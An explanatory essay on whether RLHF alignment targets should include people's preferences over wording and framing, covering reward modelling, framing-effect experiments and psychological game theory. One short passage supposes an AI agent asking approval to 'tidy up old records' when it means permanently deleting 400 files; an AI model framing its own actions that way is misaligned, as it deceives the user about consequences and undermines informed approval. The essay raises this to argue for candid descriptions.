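# Should AI alignment targets include preferences over framing and wording?

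## What does it mean to prefer one wording over another?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, or as those systems should act. An alignment target is what developers train or instruct a system to aim at, such as people's preferences, a set of social norms or a written specification. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a good part of the target comes from human judgements. People read pairs of responses and pick the better one, and training pushes the model towards the kind they pick. They are judging text, so their choices reflect its wording as well as its content.

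Suppose a chatbot that helps patients think about treatment is describing an operation with a known record. It can report that 90 of 100 patients survive or that 10 of 100 die, and both statements describe the same record. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) cites a 1982 finding that even experienced physicians evaluate treatments quite differently depending on whether they see survival or mortality rates. If the people who judge the chatbot's answers also prefer the survival wording, should training on their judgements make the chatbot favour it too?

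### Outcomes, descriptions and frames

Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to options a person likes more. A preference is outcome-based if it depends only on the result for each person. In the laboratory games that supply much of the evidence, the result is how much money each player gets. In the simplest of these, the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say. A selfish player keeps everything, while a player who dislikes inequality gives half. Both preferences are outcome-based because they depend only on the two amounts.

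A language-based preference also depends on the words used to describe the actions or outcomes. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (Capraro, Di Paolo et al., 2024) reports a dictator-game experiment in which players gave less readily when the generous action was called "boost" than when it was called "donate". The sums were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

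A frame is one of several descriptions of the same choice, and a framing effect is a change in choice or judgement that a change of frame alone brings about. Description invariance is the requirement that equivalent descriptions lead to the same choice. In symbols, if *u*(*o*, *f*) is the utility of outcome *o* under frame *f*, invariance requires

$$u(o, f) = u(o, g)$$

for any two frames *f* and *g* that describe *o*. An outcome-based preference meets the requirement automatically, since the frame never enters the function.

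A person can care about more than outcomes without caring about wording. In the sender-receiver game, one player knows which of two payouts is better for the other player and sends a true or false message about it. Capraro and colleagues describe experiments in which many senders told the truth at a cost to themselves, but chose differently between the same sums when no lie was involved. Their preference was not outcome-based, but it could still be description-invariant if they would refuse to lie whatever the act was called.

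Whether two wordings are equivalent depends on certain assumptions. "90 of 100 patients survive" implies "10 die" only if both sentences cover the same period and every patient either survives or dies in it. Equivalence also depends on whether the listener can reasonably infer something from the speaker's choice of sentence. Theorists disagree about whether such inferences are reasonable, and about whether violating invariance is a mistake at all.

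### How human judgements become a training target

The standard way to turn judgements into a target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text, then train it further on good example answers until it responds to requests instead of continuing them.

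The model then produces two or more responses to the same prompt, and human raters give feedback by choosing the one they prefer. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they prefer it, but training commonly uses only which response won. The winning response may still be incorrect, because raters only have to judge it better than the alternatives.

Developers then fit a reward model to these comparisons. This is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

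$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here *r*(*A*) is the score of response *A* to the prompt. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged.

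In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only approximates people's judgements, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same comparisons without a separate reward model, but it still assumes the Bradley-Terry formula.

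The medical example shows what this machinery can do to a mild preference about wording. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the survival sentence wins 70% of comparisons with the mortality sentence. The fitted gap between their scores is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The survey gives the best policy under the drift penalty as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

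where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π_ref the starting model and τ the strength of the penalty. If the starting model used the two sentences equally often and no others, a penalty strength of 1 reproduces the raters' 70%. At 0.5 the survival sentence appears 84% of the time, and at 0.1 more than 99.9%. A leaning among raters can end up as a near-fixed habit in the model.

The formula does not record why a response won. Liu and colleagues use a real comparison in which someone had asked who the South African president was. A response that named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking a recent source beat one that gave only the name Jacob Zuma. The winning response was more current, longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these differences mattered.

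RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics, where better phrasing earns no reward. But Lambert describes the preference stage as "largely about *style* of language", along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If so, preferences over wording are a large part of what this stage teaches.

### Four places where wording enters

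Some people who argue about wording in feedback mean the wording of the instructions given to raters. A rater asked to pick the more reassuring answer about the operation may choose differently from one asked to pick the more informative answer, though both read the same two sentences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested something similar with a driving game in which a vehicle collects coins and heads for a goal. People compared pairs of short drives, and in one experiment the researchers changed only the question they asked about each pair. Answers moved towards the pattern the researchers wanted, but the change was significant only for particular patterns in particular settings. The game is quite different from a chatbot, but it isolates the problem because its rewards stayed fixed while the expressed preferences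 changed. The Bradley-Terry formula includes the prompt and the response but not the question put to the rater, so the scores include any influence of that question without identifying it.

Framing can also enter through the user's prompt. One patient asks "What are my chances of coming through this?" and another asks "How likely is it to kill me?" Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, note that the options a language model suggests are sensitive to how someone formulates the decision problem. An assistant that carries on in the user's terms will frame its answers to these two patients differently, even though no one decided that it should.

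Most discussions of style are about the response being judged. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warm one first acknowledges the stress and then gives much the same advice. A rater who picks the warm reply is choosing mostly on manner.

Finally, the wording may describe an action that the system takes or recommends. An AI agent might ask its user to approve "tidying up old records" or "permanently deleting 400 files" when both phrases describe the same change to the disk. This case is closest to the economists' games because the label describes an action with its own consequences. A preference for the nicer phrase could also do the most harm here, because a rater or user may see the phrase but never see the consequences. Han and colleagues stress that language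 models both respond to descriptions of decisions and write descriptions that people then act on.

### What counts as an outcome for a chatbot

In the dictator game, the outcome is easy to distinguish from its description because the outcome is money and the description is the wording of the instructions. The two are much harder to distinguish for a chatbot, because its output is itself language.

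RLHF takes its mathematics from a theory of choice among outcomes. As Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, rational choice theory represents a person's preferences as a utility function over outcomes, and RLHF and DPO both assume that human preferences fit such a function. But RLHF scores a piece of text, given a prompt. If the text is the outcome, then "90 of 100 patients survive" and "10 of 100 patients die" are two different outcomes, and preferring one to the other doesn't violate description invariance.

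For some requests, this view is right. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, then asked readers which was better. No fact about the world settles that question, and a developer who removed every preference over wording would remove everything the user asked for.

That view suits the operation poorly, because the patient wants to know about survival and death, which are facts outside the conversation. Whether a preference between the two sentences is language-based depends on what counts as the outcome. If the outcome is the information conveyed, the sentences are equivalent (given the conditions above) and the preference is language-based. If the outcome is what happens to the patient afterwards, including whether they consent, how frightened they are and whether they live, the sentences can lead to different outcomes, and someone who prefers the survival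 sentence because it spares patients distress has an outcome-based preference.

So the same click by the same rater can count as either kind of preference, depending on what one includes in the outcome. The disagreement over alignment targets is sharpest in the middle case, where two texts convey the same facts about the same options, but people still prefer one text or decide differently depending on which one they read.

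### Three candidate answers

One answer is to filter out wording effects. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that feedback may not reflect genuine preferences. They use the medical case in percentages and list consistency across equivalent wordings among the marks of a genuine preference. They think a reward model should not learn systematic variation with surface wording, but they would keep some unstable answers because these carry a partial signal that developers can weigh accordingly. For the assistant, filtering would mean closing the 0.85-point gap, so that *r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*′) whenever *y* and *y*′ are equivalent answers to the same prompt. Some other consideration would then have to decide which one the assistant gives. A developer could remove the effect of the survival frame and still reward clear sentences over muddled ones.

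Another answer is to keep wording effects as preferences. Capraro and colleagues (2024) reject the "consequentialist assumption" that the utility of a decision depends solely on its economic outcomes, and hold that utility functions must take the language of the options into account. They consider this urgent because chatbots now present people with options in health, finance and business. Read as a proposal for alignment targets, their view would leave the gap in the raters' preferences as it is, and the assistant would give people the survival figure because they like hearing it. That reading goes further than the paper, which is mainly about describing human behaviour. Capraro and colleagues also warn that linguistic bias in a chatbot could lead people down paths they do not want. A developer could use a theory that predicts framing effects either to cater to them or to counteract them.

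The remaining answer is to model the norms and expectations that produce wording effects, and to aim at those. Words then matter because they convey what others will do, what they expect and what they would approve of. Economists can already model such expectations with psychological games, in which a player's utility depends on beliefs as well as on actions and payoffs. For instance, a traveller may tip a taxi driver in a foreign country because they would feel guilty giving less than the driver expects. For AI systems, Tan and colleagues propose replacing preferences as the target with normative standards that suit a system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on. Designers of the medical assistant would then ask what patients are entitled to expect from someone who reports a surgical risk, rather than which sentence raters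 like or how to make the two score the same. The standard might require both figures. It might also treat the sentences differently, if patients commonly hear "10 die" as a warning against the operation and the assistant intends no warning.

A developer need not give the same answer in all four places where wording plays a role. Without contradiction, it could keep raters' preference for a warm reply to a panicking user, filter out the effect of how the question shown to raters is worded, and require an agent to describe its own actions candidly.

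## Do people choose differently when only the words change?

The 1982 finding about survival and mortality rates comes from McNeil and colleagues, who asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living another five years, but about 10 in 100 died during it or soon after, while nobody died during radiation. In the group that read how many patients lived through each stage, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the group that read how many died. People seem to give more weight to the difference between 10 immediate deaths and none than to the same difference described as 90 immediate survivors and 100.

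Tversky and Kahneman had published the best-known experiment of this kind a year earlier. Participants imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with nobody saved otherwise, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, with 600 deaths otherwise. These are the same two programmes, but only 22% of this group took the certain one. The result has replicated better than many in psychology. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, they found the effect again, at about half its original size.

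Participants in these experiments lost nothing whichever answer they gave. Economists therefore prefer games with real payments, where being swayed by the wording can cost the player money.

### Names and labels when others are involved

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students, and in a second experiment Israeli pilots, play repeated rounds of this game under the name "Community Game" or "Wall Street Game". People cooperated more under the community name, a result with which *Human behaviour through a LENS* (Capraro, 2025) opens its review of wording effects. Among the students, about two thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one third in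 the "Wall Street Game". The name mattered far more than expected by people who were asked to predict the players' behaviour, and the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

That is a large effect for a name. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) kept the wording the same and raised the payment for mutual cooperation across four versions of the game. Cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. The two studies had different participants and payments, so the comparison is rough, but changing the name had an effect in the same range as a substantial change in payment.

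Framing can change people's choices even without openly moral or competitive words. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019), in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, avoided even "give" and "take". They gave each of two players 100 tokens and let them choose how much to cooperate. In the first frame, players could transfer their own tokens to the other player, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent. In the second, players could transfer the other player's tokens to themselves, and the experimenters doubled whatever they left behind. Every choice in one frame has a counterpart in the other with the same payoffs. Across 106 players, average cooperation was more than twice as high in the first frame.

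The players may have responded to the name because it changed what they expected their partners to do, not because they cared about the words. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player's earnings depend on what the other person does, and many people will cooperate only with someone who will cooperate back. To them, the name "Community Game" suggests that their partner is more likely to cooperate. They would respond to it even if their preferences depended on money alone.

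In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts it or turns it down, in which case neither gets anything. This removes some of the guesswork, because in the usual version the responder sees the offer before deciding and has no move left to predict. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2017), in *Costly punishment in the ultimatum game evokes moral concern*, varied how the instructions described a refusal. Responders turned down low offers more often when it was called "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it was called "reducing the proposer's payoff". Both phrases are accurate, but the first describes refusing a bad deal and the second describes harming someone, and the responders' moral views of the act changed with the wording.

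In the equity-efficiency trade-off game, one person chooses whether to pay themselves and two others equal amounts or a larger total, divided unequally. Capraro and Rand (2018), in *Do the right thing*, found that people leaned towards the equal option when the options were labelled "more fair" and "less fair", and towards the larger total when they were labelled "more generous" and "less generous". Tappin and Capraro (2018) found similar results in a refined version of the game. It is hard to call these labels misleading, since an equal split is arguably fairer and a larger total arguably more generous. Each pair draws attention to one way the options differ. But Capraro and Rand also got people to favour either option by calling it the "nice" thing to do, which a participant could easily read as a hint about what the experimenter wanted.

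### One word in the dictator game

The dictator game suits the question best because the recipient makes no choices. A dictator who cares only about the two payments has no reason to respond to a label unless it conveys some fact about the situation.

In *The power of moral words*, Capraro and Vanzo (2019) asked each participant to choose who would get all of a 50-cent sum, themselves or another participant. With only two options, they could change the verb and leave the rest of the instructions alone. One condition offered "steal from the other participant" or "don't steal from the other participant", another offered "give to" or "don't give to", and so on for six verbs in total. They analysed responses from 567 Americans they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

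| Wording of the choice | Share who let the other person have the money |
|---|---|
| Boost / don't boost | 5% |
| Give / don't give | 9% |
| Donate / don't donate | 12% |
| Demand / don't demand | 15% |
| Take / don't take | 15% |
| Steal / don't steal | 30% |

Capraro and Vanzo report the highest and lowest figures directly, and the other four are calculated from their regression coefficients. Only "steal" differs significantly from every other verb. "Boost" differs significantly from "demand", "take" and "steal", but its difference from "donate" is only marginally significant, even though later reviews quote it as an example of the power of labels. Six verbs make fifteen pairs, and with that many comparisons the weaker differences could be due to chance. There were fewer than a hundred people per verb on average, so 5% is about five people.

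Another reason for doubt is that the study excluded about 22% of the original observations, either as duplicates or because participants failed one of two questions checking that they understood the payments. Participants answered those questions after reading the label, so if some verbs confused more people than others, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5% and 30%, but it could have widened or narrowed it.

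To find out why the verbs mattered, Capraro and Vanzo asked 221 new people to rate the morality of each option, from "extremely wrong" to "extremely right". They then subtracted the rating of the selfish option from the rating of the generous one. The larger this moral gap for a verb, the more often dictators in the original experiment had given the money away, and a single coefficient fitted all six verbs. The raters hadn't made the choice themselves, so they weren't justifying their own behaviour. But six verbs are too few to test the explanation thoroughly, and they differ in more than their moral gap. "Steal", for example, implies that the money already belongs to the other person. The instructions said only that 50 cents were available, so participants had no other evidence about whose money it was.

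People seem to know that such wording influences others' choices. Capraro describes a later experiment in which recipients could choose the wording that dictators would read, and they tended to choose wording likely to earn them more.

### Where the effect disappears

The clearest failures to find a framing effect also come from the dictator game. Dreber and colleagues (2013), cited by Goerg and colleagues, tested whether social frames affect generosity in three large experiments. One recruited people on a campus, and the other two ran online with up to a dollar at stake. The researchers called the task a "giving", "taking" or "keeping" game, and in one experiment they also changed the verb for the action from the neutral "transfer" to "give" or "keep". The name made no detectable difference in any of the three experiments (p = 0.42, 0.57 and 0.86), and neither did the verb (p = 0.93).

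These results fit quite well with those of the six-verb experiment, though at first they seem to contradict them. Capraro and Vanzo found no significant difference between "give" and "take" either. Their participants responded mainly to "steal", which implies that anyone who chooses it is doing wrong. Dreber and colleagues used no word that strong. They also let dictators divide the money, whereas Capraro and Vanzo made participants choose between everything and nothing. A label may need to carry a moral charge before it changes what people do with their own money, and milder relabelling may do little when people have no partner whose behaviour they need to predict.

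Goerg and colleagues tested that last idea by running a dictator version of their token game with people from the same subject pool. The dictator could transfer tokens from their own account to the recipient's, or from the recipient's account to their own. The language was again neutral and the payoffs matched. Among 96 dictators, the direction of the transfer made no significant difference (p = 0.70), though it had produced a large gap in the prisoner's dilemma. The estimate for the dictator game is close to zero but imprecise, with a standard error about two and a half times its size, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

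The wider literature on giving and taking is split. Two early studies, by Swope and colleagues in 2008 and by Krupka and Weber in 2013, found that dictators were more generous when the task was to take money the recipient already held. Several later teams did not find this, though some found other effects. Goerg and colleagues mention one experiment in which the average stayed the same but choices became more extreme, and another in which the frame changed people's views about fair sharing but not what they gave. Taking frames reduce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they tend to increase generosity in the dictator game when they have any effect. How nice or nasty a word sounds therefore can't predict the direction of the effect in both games.

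Seemingly neutral instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Bergh and Wichardt (2018), in *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, compared three standard sets of dictator-game instructions in a classroom. Some led students to see the task as dividing a sum, and others as being generous with their own money. Recipients got 52% on average in the first case and 35% in the second. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they saw such games and found that people understood the same game in quite different ways, depending partly on which game they had played before. Two laboratories can therefore use the same pair of labels but run different comparisons, because the rest of the instructions also affects what kind of situation participants think they are in.

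Capraro and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 12 dictator-game papers with 61 sets of instructions. They asked the language model GPT-4 to rate, on a seven-point scale, how positive each of three choices (keeping everything, sharing equally and giving everything) would seem to people in the country of the experiment. They needed ratings that took context into account because an older tool that scores single words had rated "give" and "take" as equally neutral, although people did not. Dictators gave more when the instructions made generous actions sound better relative to selfish ones (pooled coefficient 0.08, 95% interval 0.04 to 0.13).

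The pooled result includes the experiments by Dreber and colleagues, so it doesn't rest only on studies that found an effect. But it can't isolate the effect of wording. In one of the papers, some conditions used real payments and others hypothetical ones, and in other papers the instructions changed facts about the players' roles. GPT-4 may have picked up these differences in substance as well as differences in phrasing.

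Recent replications offer little reassurance that such effects are reliable. FORRT's *On the interpretation of bribery in a laboratory corruption game*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed 2026 attempt to repeat a 2016 bribery experiment on moral frames. One failure is weak evidence about other games, but it was not unusual. A large replication effort published the same year covered 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and about half held up. Capraro also lists studies in which reminders of moral norms had no effect on honesty, and one in which they made people more self-serving.

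There is solid evidence that survival and mortality frames change people's choices, and reasonable evidence that strong moral words do. Changing "give" to "transfer" may have no effect. This is a reason not to treat every difference in wording as a likely source of distortion in feedback on chatbots.

### When the words stay and the choice still changes

Some of the best evidence that people care about more than money involves no relabelling. Gneezy (2005) measured how much a dislike of lying explains why senders in the sender-receiver game tell the truth even when it loses them money. In the version with the most to gain, a sender who misled the receiver would probably earn $15 instead of $5, and the receiver would get $5 instead of $15. About half of the senders lied. Gneezy then offered other people the same two payouts without any message, adjusting the odds to allow for receivers who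 might ignore what they were told. About 90% took the $15. If people cared only about the payments, the two figures should have been about the same.

Many people are also honest when nobody can catch them lying. In an experiment by Fischbacher and Heusi (2008), participants rolled a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. The experimenters couldn't check individual reports, but by comparing how often each number was reported with how often honest people would report it, they estimated that 39% of participants were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Many of the rest lied a little, claiming a better roll than they had but not the best one. If people cared only about money, everyone would report the highest-paying number. Adding a fixed dislike of lying doesn't explain the partial liars either, because they could have earned more by telling a bigger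 lie that they would have disliked no more.

List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, changed the available options. Two players each received $5, and one of them, the dictator, received another $5 and could give any part of it to the other player. In this standard version, 17 of 24 dictators gave something. When a different group could also take $1 from the recipient, 16 of 46 gave something. When dictators could take as much as $5, only 5 of 50 gave anything, and at least half took $4.50 or more.

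A dictator who ranks final payments in a fixed order will change their choice only if they prefer the new option. If you would rather give $2 than nothing, the chance to take $1 doesn't alter that ranking. So adding the option may raise the share of dictators who take, but it should not raise the share who leave the recipient's money as it was. Capraro and colleagues put the share who took the dollar at about 20%, which means that some 45% neither gave nor took, compared with 29% in the standard version. The standard version had only 24 people, so a gap of this size could be chance, but their review also notes that other researchers obtained similar results, which strengthens the case.

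List's remaining condition gets less attention but makes a simpler comparison, because the possible payments were the same as in the earlier condition. Dictators could again take up to $5, but both players had earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour. Only 13 of 47 dictators took anything, and two thirds neither gave nor took money. List argues that people infer which social norm applies from the options available and where the money came from. Giving nothing looks selfish when it is the worst you can do, but restrained when you could have taken money from the other player.

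### What these experiments refute

The theory in trouble is one in which utility depends on money payments alone. Write such a utility as *u*(*s*, *r*), where *s* is the dictator's payment and *r* the recipient's. In the six-verb experiment every participant faced the same comparison, in dollars:

$$u(0.50,\, 0) \quad \text{against} \quad u(0,\, 0.50)$$

The function doesn't include the verb. Capraro and Vanzo assigned people to verbs at random, so if the function were right, the shares who gave the money away should have differed only by chance, whatever mixture of selfishness, altruism and dislike of inequality the participants had. A difference as large as the one between "boost" and "steal" would then be very unlikely. Adding a concern for the other player's payment doesn't help, since that payment, *r*, is already in the function. The function also fails to explain the results of the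 lying and taking experiments, which didn't change the labels.

A broader theory of outcomes can still explain these results. If the outcome includes whether the player lied, a dislike of lying explains Gneezy's results without any role for wording. List's workers may likewise have disliked taking what someone else had earned, however the act was described.

It is harder to tell whether the verb "steal" changed only the wording. A defender of outcome-based theories could argue that it told participants who owned the 50 cents, and that they cared about ownership. If so, plainly stating that the money belonged to the other person should raise giving as much as the word does. Capraro and Vanzo did not test this. Goerg and colleagues came closest, with a dictator game in which they placed the tokens in the recipient's account and described this neutrally. It made no detectable difference, but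 tokens that an experimenter has just handed out may not feel like anyone's property. List's results with mail sorters suggest that people respect ownership more when someone has worked for the money.

Defenders of a theory of outcome-based preferences can't add features to the outcome without limit. If "being called stealing" counts as part of the outcome, the theory can fit any framing effect and differs only in name from a theory of language-based preferences.

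## Do words matter because they change what people expect of each other?

The name "Community Game" may have worked by changing what players expected their partners to do, and perhaps also what they thought their partners hoped to get. Economists study both kinds of expectation in psychological game theory, and some have run experiments to separate their effects from those of a direct preference for certain words.

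### Beliefs inside the utility function

A first-order belief is a belief about what people will do, and a second-order belief is a belief about someone else's first-order belief. If the recipient in a dictator game expects to receive $4, that is a first-order belief. If the dictator thinks the recipient expects $4, that is a second-order belief, and it may be wrong.

In ordinary game theory, players use beliefs about each other to predict which outcome an action will lead to, but their utility depends only on the outcome. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) lets utility depend on beliefs as well. In its opening example, a woman can send a man flowers or chocolates. He likes both, and she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever she thinks he doesn't expect.

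In equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs match what people do and think. If she were certain to send chocolates, he would expect them, and knowing this, she would want to send flowers instead. The same argument rules out flowers. In the only equilibrium, she chooses each gift half the time, so he can't tell which is coming. No fixed pair of utilities for the two gifts could force her to randomise like this, because an ordinary game with one active player and a finite number of options always has an equilibrium in which that player makes a definite choice.

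The 1989 theory covered only the beliefs that players hold before the game begins. In *Dynamic psychological games* (2009), Battigalli and Dufwenberg extended it to beliefs that change during play, which matter if a surprising move makes a player grateful or angry. Their later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (2020), applies the theory to motives including guilt, disappointment, anger, reciprocity and concern for reputation.

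Equilibrium assumes that players predict each other correctly, which is demanding for experiments on labels. A student who sees the "Community Game" for the first time has had no chance to learn how others interpret the name. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, call the assumption "very questionable" and offer alternatives. Researchers can still use the theory to predict what a player with particular beliefs would do, whether or not those beliefs are right.

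### Guilt aversion

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expect. In the simplest version in the survey, player *i* has the utility

$$u_i = m_i - \theta_i \max(0,\ E_j - m_j)$$

where *m* is the money each player ends up with, *E*ⱼ is the amount that player *j* expected, and θᵢ measures how much *i* minds letting *j* down. Player *i* can't observe *E*ⱼ, so a second-order belief has to stand in for it.

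Here is an invented example. A dictator has $10, gives away *g*, and has the utility

$$10 - g - 1.5 \max(0,\ e - g)$$

where *e* is what she thinks the recipient expects. As long as she is giving less than *e*, another dollar costs her $1 and spares her guilt worth $1.50, so she gives it. Beyond *e*, another dollar costs $1 and spares her nothing. She therefore gives exactly *e*. If one label makes her think the recipient expects $4, she gives $4. If another makes her think the recipient expects $1, she gives $1. Her utility function is the same in both cases and doesn't mention the label. With a guilt parameter below 1 instead of 1.5, she would give nothing under either.

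It also matters how sure she is of what the recipient expects. Suppose she thinks $1 and $4 are equally likely. Each dollar after the first then has only a 50% chance of sparing her guilt. That chance is worth 75 cents to her, less than the dollar she would give up, so she stops at $1. A label could make her more generous just by making her surer of what the recipient expects.

The example has many equilibria. If the recipient expects $3 and the dictator knows it, she gives $3, so the expectation is correct. The same is true of every amount from $0 to $10, so a label can determine which one occurs. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2010) illustrates this with an imaginary dictator game over $1,000. Dictators might give half if it is called the "let's-split-a-grand game" but only small change if it is called the "German tipping game",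 because the name changes how much they think recipients expect.

Guilt aversion could explain part of the effect of the word "steal" in the six-verb experiment. Each dictator either kept 50 cents or let the other person have it. If a dictator thinks the recipient expects to get the money with probability β, keeping it causes guilt worth θ × β × 50 cents, so a guilt-averse dictator gives it up when θβ is at least 1. With θ at 1.5, β must be at least two thirds. The word "steal" might raise β past that threshold, but only for dictators who assumed that recipients had read the same words. Capraro and Vanzo collected ratings of right and wrong but did not ask about expectations, so their data can't rule out this explanation.

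The formula's weakness is that it makes players feel guilty for disappointing even unreasonable expectations. If the recipient in the invented example expected all $10, the dictator would hand over all $10. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that this may be unrealistic. They imagine a taxi driver who expects everything in a passenger's wallet, and suggest that the passenger might find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. People may feel bound only by expectations they consider fair, in which case a theory of guilt also needs an account of norms.

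### Kindness and appearances

Reciprocity is the wish to treat kind people kindly and unkind people unkindly. Matthew Rabin modelled it in 1993, in the first application of psychological game theory to a specific motive. Beliefs matter to reciprocity because whether an act is kind depends on what the person doing it expected it to do. A label that leads players to expect generosity from others can therefore make them want to be generous in return.

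When one person expects more of another, guilt and reciprocity can have opposite effects. In a trust game, the first player can put money under the second player's control and hope that the second player shares it. The surer the first player was of getting a share, the more disappointed they will be without one, so a guilt-averse second player is more inclined to share. But a first player who felt sure of a return was making an investment more than doing a favour, so a reciprocal second player is less inclined to share.

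People may also care about what others believe they have done. This could explain why some people in the die-rolling experiment lied only partially, which a fixed dislike of lying could not explain. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018) assumed that people dislike being thought to have cheated, and dislike it more the more cheating others suspect. If everyone reported honestly, nobody would suspect a top report, so people would be tempted to make one. But if everyone did, a top report would look very suspicious, and people who cared enough about appearances would report something lower. When this concern is strong enough, some people must lie a little in any equilibrium. Gneezy and colleagues (2018) then ran a version in which an observer could see the real roll. A modest lie no longer helped people avoid suspicion, and behaviour moved towards telling either the truth or the biggest lie, as the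 theory predicts.

Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) gave dictators $10 to divide with a recipient, but let them leave with $9 instead. If they left, the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been anything to divide. Some dictators left, even though they could have had $10 by staying and giving nothing, so a preference over payments alone can't explain their choice, as Capraro and colleagues also point out. Concern for appearances can explain it, and so can guilt about disappointing the recipient, since a recipient who never hears of the game expects nothing from it.

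### One name, two equilibria

A label can also affect behaviour when players care only about their own money, if the best move depends on what the other player does. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe two games with identical payoffs:

| Your move | The other plays *a* | The other plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | You get 9 | You get 0 |
| *b* | You get 8 | You get 7 |

Suppose the same game can be called the "let's-get-9 game" or the "let's-get-7 game". Two players each choose *a* or *b*. Choosing *a* earns you 9 if the other player also chooses *a* and 0 if not, while choosing *b* earns you 8 if the other player chooses *a* and 7 if they choose *b*. There are two equilibria, because neither player gains by switching alone when both choose *a* or both choose *b*. If *p* is the chance that the other player chooses *a*, then *a* is your best choice only when 9*p* > 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or *p*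 > 7/8. A name that raises *p* from 80% to 90% therefore changes your best choice from *b* to *a*, even if you have no preference between the names.

What players expect of each other can affect their choices in a prisoner's dilemma if they care about more than their own money. Defecting earns a player more money whatever the other does. In an experiment in Stockholm, each player got 50 Swedish kronor if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator 5. Suppose, for illustration, that players dislike being ahead and lose 0.6 of a point of utility for every krona of their lead. Defecting against a cooperator puts them 75 kronor ahead and is worth 80 − 45 = 35, less than the 50 they would get by cooperating. Against a defector, defecting is still better, at 20 to 5.

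These players want to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. They do best by cooperating when

$$50p + 5(1-p) > 35p + 20(1-p)$$

which holds when the chance *p* that the other player cooperates is more than one half. Again there are two equilibria, and a name can help players settle on one of them. The preferences in this example are entirely outcome-based.

### Removing the need to guess

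Both explanations predict that people cooperate more in the "Community Game", so repeating that experiment can't distinguish them. A better test is to vary whether players need to predict what their partner will do. When they have nothing to predict, the name should still increase cooperation if it makes people want to cooperate, but not if it works by changing their predictions.

Ellingsen, Johannesson, Mollerstrom and Munkhammar published such a test in 2012, and Mollerstrom's *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013) gives a full account. In the first of three experiments, 448 students made decisions in a single round of the Stockholm game. In half of the experiment, both players chose for themselves, and 26% cooperated in the "Stock Market Game" compared with 45% in the "Community Game". In the other half, a computer chose the partner's move, and the partner knew nothing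 about the game. The label effect nearly disappeared, with 27% cooperating under one name and 29% under the other. The difference in the label effect between the two halves was significant (one-sided p = 0.028).

This is hard to explain if the word "community" simply makes people want to cooperate. It is also hard to explain with the simplest theory of expectations, in which the name makes players expect cooperation and they want to match it. The researchers told players that the computer would cooperate as often as real people had in the corresponding game, without saying how often that was. Anyone who thought the community name made people cooperate should have expected the computer to cooperate more too, so a player who only wanted to match a cooperative move had the same reason to respond to the name as when playing a person.

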